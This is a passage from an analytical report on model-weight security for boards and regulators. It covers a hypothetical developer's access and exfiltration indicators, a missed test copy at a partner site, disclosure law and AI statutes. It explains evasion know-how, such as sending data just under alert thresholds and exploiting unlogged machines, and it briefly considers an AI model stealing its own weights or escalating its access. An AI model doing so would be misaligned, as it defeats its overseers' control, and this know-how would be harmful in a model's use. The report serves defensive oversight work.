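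Calder based its amber limit on access on its own records, which showed that the number of people with access had never passed 39 in two years. Records are easy to get and show what is normal, but they can't show whether normal is safe. By this method, a company that has always given 300 people access would set its limit at about 300, and a new site would have no records to use. A limit that moves with the record can also miss slow growth. If Calder raised an alarm only when access grew by 10% in a quarter, growth of 9% a quarter would nearly double the number in two years without triggering the alarm.

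Records also help account for chance. With 20 copying tests a quarter, a team that stops 98% of them on average will miss at least one in about a third of quarters, but two or more in only 6%. A red limit of one miss would mark a good team red every few quarters, so Calder set the limit at two and made a single miss amber. Calder writes the reasoning next to every limit, and anyone who later asks to raise a limit must say which part of the reasoning has changed.

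### Why the ten figures should stay separate

Directors often ask for one overall score. Suppose Calder scores each of ten independent routes to the weights as 100 for green, 50 for amber or 0 for red, then averages the scores.

| Quarter | State of the ten routes | Average score | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All amber, each with a 0.5% chance of theft | 50 | 4.9% |
| Second | Nine green at 0.1% each, one red at 30% | 90 | 30.6% |

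The score rises by 40 points while the chance of theft grows sixfold, because a thief needs only one open route. Halving the risk on all nine green routes would lower the total risk from 30.6% to 30.3%, while cutting the red route's risk to 1% would lower the total to 1.9%. Giving some routes more weight in the average does not solve this, since Calder would have to set the weights before knowing which route would fail.

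Safeguards on the same route support one another because a thief has to get past all of them. A key that is 95 days old is less alarming if its thief would still need a second person's approval and 28 hours without being noticed. A red indicator is therefore a reason to check the routes it affects, some of which may still be well defended.

Calder instead reports the least protected route to the weights. Each month its staff list the ways an outsider or an insider could reach the weights and take them out, and note which safeguards on each route have passed a recent test. They put the route with the fewest such safeguards at the top of the board's page, above the ten indicators. Counting safeguards is crude, since one strong barrier can protect as well as three weak ones, but it doesn't require invented probabilities. The list will be incomplete, so the red team adds any missing route it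 finds.

### A new partner comes online

In week four of a quarter, a compute partner opens a site for Calder's researchers and loads an unreleased model onto it. Nine of the partner's administrators and two more Calder engineers can now access the weights. The partner lists 18 machines, all of which send logs.

At the end of week six, testers send a 125-gigabyte file of random numbers out of the new site at half the permitted speed. The transfer takes 56 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning, and nobody notices. The testers tell the defenders on Tuesday. While investigating why they missed it, the defenders find 12 machines that were not on the partner's list and had never sent a log. Coverage at the site had been 60%, not 100%, since it opened 22 days earlier.

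| Indicator | Start of quarter | After the test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective access | 36 | 47 | Amber |
| Missed copying tests | 0 | 1 | Amber |
| Log coverage at the worst site | 100% | 60% | Red |
| The other seven | Within limits | Within limits | Green |

Across the whole company, 418 of 430 machines (97%) were sending logs, so a company-wide figure would not have crossed the red limit. The head of detection takes the weights off the site and returns them five days later, once all 30 machines send logs and the defenders have stopped a repeat test. By the end of the quarter, management can truthfully report that one red limit was crossed and the problem resolved.

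The board should first ask whether anyone else copied the weights during those 22 days, since the full 2 terabytes could have left in 18.5 days at the capped speed. The board can't answer this from the missing logs, but it can check the gateway's count of bytes leaving the site. If the gateway recorded 150 gigabytes, the test accounts for 125, and the unexplained 25 are far short of a dangerous copy. If it recorded 400, management has to explain the other 275 before it can call the matter resolved.

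Directors should next ask who checked the partner's figures. Calder accepted an incorrect list of machines, and it may have relied on the same source for the number of administrators and the assurance that none of them can act alone. An auditor could count the machines and interview the administrators on site. Directors should also ask why the weights arrived before the site had passed a copying test.

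Finally, they should ask about the next partner. Another nine administrators would bring effective access to 56 people, and management may want a higher limit. By the formula Calder used, the yearly chance would be 0.6% with 56 people, instead of 0.5%. A board that agrees to a higher limit should say which other risk will get a smaller share of the 1%.

### Indicators proposed for internal models

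*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out what developers should report about models that their own staff use. It covers two sources of harm, a misbehaving AI system and a malicious insider, and examines whether each has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

For insiders, opportunity includes the number of employees and contractors at each level of access: sending requests to a model, training it further, and reading its weights. Delaney and colleagues include the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, and they separately count the people who can use versions with reduced safety filters. Calder's single count makes neither distinction. The distinction about safety filters matters for theft because someone who stole an unfiltered version would have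 no refusals to remove.

They also ask whether AI models can raise their own level of access, and what share of known bad behaviour the monitoring systems catch. In their scheme, the model itself may steal its weights by copying them out. Calder could cover that case by having an AI agent run some of its copying tests under an engineer's login.

Their list sets no limits for its indicators and includes no measure of copying time or patching. It mostly leaves out outside hackers because they think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. They also count a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety if vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong, but that number mainly depends on the threshold for flagging someone.

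Delaney and colleagues' timing rule is stricter than quarterly board reporting, because a developer would report every three months and also within 14 days of any increase in the means, motive or opportunity for harm. At Calder, opportunity increased the day the partner's site opened, so a report would have been due before the missed test. That report would probably have repeated the partner's wrong list. However, Delaney and colleagues also want each report to give the strongest arguments against its conclusion, and one would have been that Calder had not checked the list. The rule applies only to systems riskier than anything the developer has released, so it would not have required an extra report if the site had held only released models.

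### Anthropic's security goals

Anthropic publishes dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and logs changes to them. The table lists the goals that relate to weight security, as Anthropic (2026) described them on 19 October.

| Goal | Target date | State in October 2026 | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start long-range security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects | That Anthropic named the projects |
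| First phase of a prototype for working under extreme security | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", by Anthropic's account | Nothing without a visit |
| Prototype that ties a model's outputs to one set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Achieved, by Anthropic's account | The link itself, if Anthropic let customers verify it |
| Central records of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open | Monitoring rates, when Anthropic publishes them |
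| Improvements across many areas of internal security | 1 July 2027 | Open, and now includes data-centre and platform security | Little without the full list |

Anthropic moved the May deadline ten days beforehand because it wanted the same staff to work on the broader improvements first. It also said it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Both statements can be true if models answer requests in isolation while research stays outside. The prototype work did not focus on physical security, although the original goal had included it.

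The projects Anthropic did not choose would have moved Calder's indicators more directly. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the candidates included continuous vetting of people in high-risk jobs and a trial in which staff, including researchers, would use models only through software interfaces and never handle raw weights. The trial could sharply reduce effective access. The output-checking prototype Anthropic built guards against someone secretly altering or replacing a model, but it would not stop a thief from copying one.

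Anthropic introduces its broadest goal by saying that security depends on the weakest link, but the goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements. Like an average score, this test can be met while a serious gap remains. If Anthropic finished 36 of 40 improvements, one of the four unfinished ones could leave a route to the weights open. A better test would name the improvements that close a route on their own and require all of them.

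The roadmap's only completed red-teaming goal is also easy to misread. Anthropic built an automated system that matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, but the contest was to get past filters against biological weapons, not to steal weights.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that these are plans Anthropic can change at any time, and that Anthropic itself decides whether its safety arguments are good enough. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't carry it out. The log gives outsiders some way to hold it to that, since anyone can see that the prototype deadline slipped by four and a half months and read the stated reason. They cannot see whether the finished work was any good.

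The goal of recording all critical AI development work is the easiest for outsiders to measure. Anthropic published its monitoring rates in August 2026, so readers of its next risk report can see whether the rates have risen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted at the end of that month, already claims wider coverage of internal agents. The monitoring must also withstand attack, which an outsider has tested. According to rud.is, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

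## What boards, investors and regulators are told

Calder's directors see ten figures because the company chose to produce them, but outsiders mostly see what the law requires a developer to disclose. The broadest such requirements in the United States are two rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, adopted in July 2023.

### What the SEC rules require

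Companies report material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which they announce important events. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*, an unsigned online summary, explains that a company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect. The deadline runs from that decision, not from discovery, but the company may not delay the decision unreasonably. The US attorney general can postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety, and the company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response if disclosed.

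Under the SEC's definition, a theft of weights counts as an incident because it is an unauthorised event that endangers the confidentiality of a company's information. Whether it is material depends on the company, so if two companies had equivalent weights stolen, only one might have to file. The estimated cost of training Gemini Ultra, nearly $200 million, is about 0.06% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. For a developer that earns most of its money from one model, the theft of that model would almost certainly be material. The SEC has said that harm to competitiveness can also be material, so Alphabet could not rely on the percentage alone.

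Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for what companies disclose outside their financial statements, requires companies to discuss cyber risk in their annual reports. A company must describe its processes for managing the risk, including whether it uses outside assessors and how it handles risk from suppliers, and state whether cyber threats have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. It must also describe management's role, name any board committee that oversees the risk, and explain how the board learns about it.

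Neither rule requires companies to disclose a number. The SEC proposed making companies disclose how often their boards discuss cybersecurity and whether any director has expertise in it, but dropped both requirements from the final rule. If Calder were listed, it could truthfully write that a board committee receives regular reports from the security chief and that outside experts test its defences, even if several of its indicators were red. But it could not describe a past break-in as a mere possibility, because the general ban on misleading investors still applies.

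### Which developers have to file

The rules cover companies with shares on a US exchange, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but not private companies. Anthropic filed a confidential draft prospectus with the SEC in June 2026 and OpenAI followed days later, according to Formosa Deportiva's July news story *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. A company can keep such a draft private while SEC staff review it, but must publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

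A prospectus has to describe the main risks of buying the shares, which can include theft of the weights. Item 106 does not apply to a prospectus, so the company would not make Item 106 disclosures until its first annual report after listing. Anthropic's filing warns about job applicants with false identities. An investor can learn from this that the threat exists, but not how many such applicants Anthropic hired or what they could access.

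### What the filings have shown

Microsoft was among the first large companies to file under Item 1.05. In January 2024 it reported that hackers working for a state had read the email of some senior executives and security staff. The hackers had broken in about six weeks earlier by guessing the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. Microsoft discovered them on 12 January and filed on 19 January. Seven weeks later it added that the hackers had used information from the emails to reach some of Microsoft's source code.

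Investors therefore learned of the break-in quickly, but learned of the weakness that made it possible only after the event. A coverage figure for multifactor authentication that included old test accounts could have shown the gap earlier, but no rule required Microsoft to publish one.

Most filings contain less than Microsoft's. The law firm Paul Hastings (2024), in its *SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Report*, reviewed 75 filings by 48 companies and found that fewer than a tenth described the incident's material impact. Companies often filed before they knew the impact. In May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporation finance division asked companies to use an item other than Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found to be material. That change makes the number of Item 1.05 filings a less reliable measure of whether breaches are becoming more common.

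The annual disclosures show who oversees cyber risk more clearly than they show what those people know. EY's yearly reviews of filings by the hundred largest US companies find that most boards assign this oversight to the audit committee. Phrases such as "regular updates" are hard to compare because they could mean monthly or yearly, and a company can say its committee reviews "key metrics" without naming them.

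*Boards Are Having the Wrong Conversations About Cybersecurity* (Pearlson and Hetner, 2023) offers a better view of practice, although its survey of 600 directors predates the rules. Only 47% served on boards that regularly interacted with the chief information security officer, and almost a third of the 600 saw the officer only at board presentations. Those directors have little chance to ask about a figure that the slides leave out.

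There is little evidence that disclosures predict breaches. *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors* (Wang, Kannan and Ulmer, 2013) found that, in older risk disclosures, companies that described steps to reduce the risk were less likely to later report a breach than companies that only described the threat. The wording may be a sign of a careful company, as multifactor authentication was in the insurance studies. But other companies can copy it, and it becomes less informative as more do. Item 106 requires every company to describe its processes, which probably makes the wording even less informative.

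### The SolarWinds case

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security before and after attackers put a backdoor in its Orion software. The case mattered to other security chiefs because the SEC relied heavily on internal documents in which staff had criticised the company's defences.

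In July 2024 the judge rejected most of the SEC's claims in the SolarWinds case. According to Perkins Coie's *SEC dismisses cyber disclosure case against SolarWinds and CISO*, the court treated most of the company's public statements before the attack as puffery, meaning praise too vague for an investor to rely on. It found that the company's filings after the attack were not misleading and that the law on internal accounting controls does not cover cybersecurity. The fraud claim over a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website survived because the statement gave specifics about matters such as passwords and access controls.

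On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped its remaining claims in the SolarWinds case. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) states that the dismissal is with prejudice, so the agency cannot bring the same claims again. It adds that the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) calls the dismissal a U-turn.

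American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* describes security chiefs' fear that the SEC would "weaponize" candid risk assessments, which would discourage staff from writing weaknesses down. A dashboard like Calder's is such an assessment, since every red entry is a dated record that management knew of a problem. The dismissal reduces the danger, but shareholders can still bring their own suits and a later SEC could take a different view.

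The surviving claim gives developers a reason to be vague in public. A court is unlikely to test a statement like "we take security seriously", but "no one person can copy our weights" can be wrong, and the company's own indicators may prove it. Precise security claims are more useful than slogans, but developers that publish them take on more legal risk.

Directors face less legal pressure than executives. Shareholders also sued SolarWinds' directors, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity between the company's stock-market listing and the discovery of the attack more than two years later. In 2022 a Delaware judge called the reporting to the board subpar but dismissed the case, because liability required bad faith and poor oversight did not amount to that. A board that never asks for weight-security figures is therefore unlikely to be liable under that standard.

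### Proposals to shrink the rules

Both SEC rules were under pressure by late 2026. Banking groups had petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, opened a review of all of Regulation S-K. Atkins (2026) argued in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* that the regulation leads companies to disclose a great deal of information that no reasonable investor needs.

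The American Bankers Association and four other groups responded by asking the SEC to rescind both items, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026). They argued that cyber risk should be disclosed under the same general principles as other risks. If the rules stay, they want legal protection for cyber disclosures and a definition of "incident" based on impact, like the one bank regulators use.

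Bank regulators require a report when an incident materially disrupts a bank's operations, or probably will. Copying a weight file doesn't disrupt operations, because customers can still use the model. If the SEC adopted the same test unchanged, a company might no longer have to report the theft of its model weights, its most valuable asset.

Another suggestion is to simplify Item 106 so that it avoids "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices", a phrase from Mondaq's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures*. Supporters of the rule might see that pressure as its main benefit, but the SEC cannot easily defend the rule on those grounds because its formal position is that disclosure exists to inform investors.

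Neither item had changed by late November. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) gave October 2026 as the target for a proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices". On 13 November the SEC proposed an overhaul of executive-pay disclosure, but the list of amended rules in its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not include Item 106. Reforms of the business, risk and governance rules were still to follow, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026).

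A separate proposal would give every newly listed company at least five years of lighter disclosure, whatever its size. A&O Shearman expects final versions of the main reforms in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026). The firm lists relief from auditors' checks of financial controls, shareholder votes on pay and detailed pay disclosures. None of these requirements concerns weight security, so under present plans OpenAI or Anthropic would have to make the same cyber disclosures as Microsoft once listed.

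### Laws that mention model weights

Investor rules treat weights like any other information. Some AI laws address them directly.

| Rule | Status | What it asks on weight security | Deadline for reporting a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | 15 days after discovery, but only if the theft caused death or injury |
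| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a similar framework | 72 hours, for the incidents the act covers |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; the law behind it is binding | State which attackers the defences should stop, and meet a list of security objectives | 5 days after learning of it |

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework if it has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company that accurately describes weak protection has complied. However, it forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. California can therefore enforce a limit of 50 people with access if the company published that limit. A company that promises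 only "appropriate access controls" risks much less, so the law creates the same incentive to be vague as the SolarWinds case did.

SB 53's reporting duty has a large gap because the law counts unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a government copied a model and quietly used it for research, the developer would probably not have to file an incident report. Developers must also send California's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Those summaries might mention a known theft, but the law does not say they must.

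New York's legislature first passed a broader definition, which covered theft of weights if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act closer to California's law, so the amended definition probably also excludes a theft that has hurt nobody. A developer's lawyers should check the final wording before the act takes effect.

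The EU code goes furthest. It covers the most capable models, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the EU's AI Act still requires Meta to protect such models and report serious incidents. A signatory states which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code's objectives include a secure register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and a review of access at least every six months. These resemble Calder's counts of copies and people, but the code sets no target numbers for them. Signatories can use other safeguards that achieve the same objectives.

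The code lists theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured. Suppose Calder learns on Monday 1 March 2027 that a thief has a full copy of its weights, and nobody has been hurt. If Calder has signed the code, it must send its first report to the EU's AI Office by 6 March. If it is also publicly listed and decides on 8 March that the theft is material, it must tell investors by 12 March. It would not yet have to report to California, and probably not to New York either.

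All these deadlines start when the company learns of an incident. Google found Ding's earliest uploads about 19 months after he made them, so none of these rules would have required a report during that time.

### The Khanna letters

On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper describes the letters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to model weights, and details of the companies' defences. He argued that a theft by China could immediately erase the US lead in AI. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

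A member of the minority party cannot compel an answer, so any replies are voluntary. They would also be hard to compare without a definition of "attempt". One company could count every malicious email and report 40,000 attempts, while another could count only intruders who got onto a machine with a route to the weights and report two. The second count is more useful, especially if the company also reports how long each intruder was on the machine and who found them.

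Congress is also interested in other ways a model's value can be taken. A House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report on Chinese AI models, released in November, attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. It recommends, among other things, sharing threat information and penalizing illicit extraction. The committee put some of its material in a classified annex, which is one way to address the problem the letters raise.

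### What to publish and what to tell only a regulator

Supporters of publishing security metrics can argue that investors and customers cannot reward good security they cannot see. A published limit is also harder to relax quietly, and outsiders who notice an error can object, as Habryka did over Anthropic's definition of insiders. Secrecy hides poor performance at least as well as it hides weaknesses from thieves, and a top-tier state already inside a network can measure the developer's defences for itself.

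Disclosing some figures would still save an attacker a lot of work. Suppose Calder disclosed that it raises an alarm when more than 5 gigabytes a day go to one destination. A thief could send 4 gigabytes a day and have the 125-gigabyte copy in 32 days. Publishing figures can also change behaviour for the worse. A company whose share price depended on its access count would have a strong reason to lower it by moving people onto a shared account.

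The danger differs so much between indicators that one rule for all of them makes little sense. The table suggests a division.

| Figure | What an attacker learns | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| People with effective access, in bands such as "under 50" | Little, since the attacker still has to identify them | Everyone |
| Number of red-team exercises, their starting points and the share of findings fixed | Little | Everyone |
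| Exit speed and time to stop a copying test | How small or slow a copy has to be | Regulator |
| Log coverage at each site | Which site to attack | Regulator; everyone once the gap has closed |
| Age of the oldest exploited flaw | Whether old attack tools are worth trying | Regulator; everyone a year later |
| Open tested routes | That a working way in exists | Regulator sees the number; only the board and auditor see the route |

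Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for reporting on safety without exposing security weaknesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes colour-coded performance indicators that show how reliably each reactor's safety systems work, but since 2004 it has withheld details of security findings that could help an attacker.

Confidential reporting also lets a regulator compare developers. If three developers each record one unusual login from the same source in a month, none has much reason for alarm, but a regulator who sees all three reports does. California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests, which makes it easier for developers to be candid. Developers' replies to a member of Congress lack that protection, because the member can publish them.

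A regulator that collects details of developers' security weaknesses becomes a target. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' assessments of their security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything, but it could not rule out unauthorised access and warned the plants. A collection of weaknesses from five frontier developers would attract more capable attackers than the chemical plants' assessments do. The regulator can reduce that risk by storing only numbers and dates and sending inspectors to read the details at the developer's offices. It also needs staff who can tell a good figure from a misleading one, but California's reports go to an office whose main work is emergency response.
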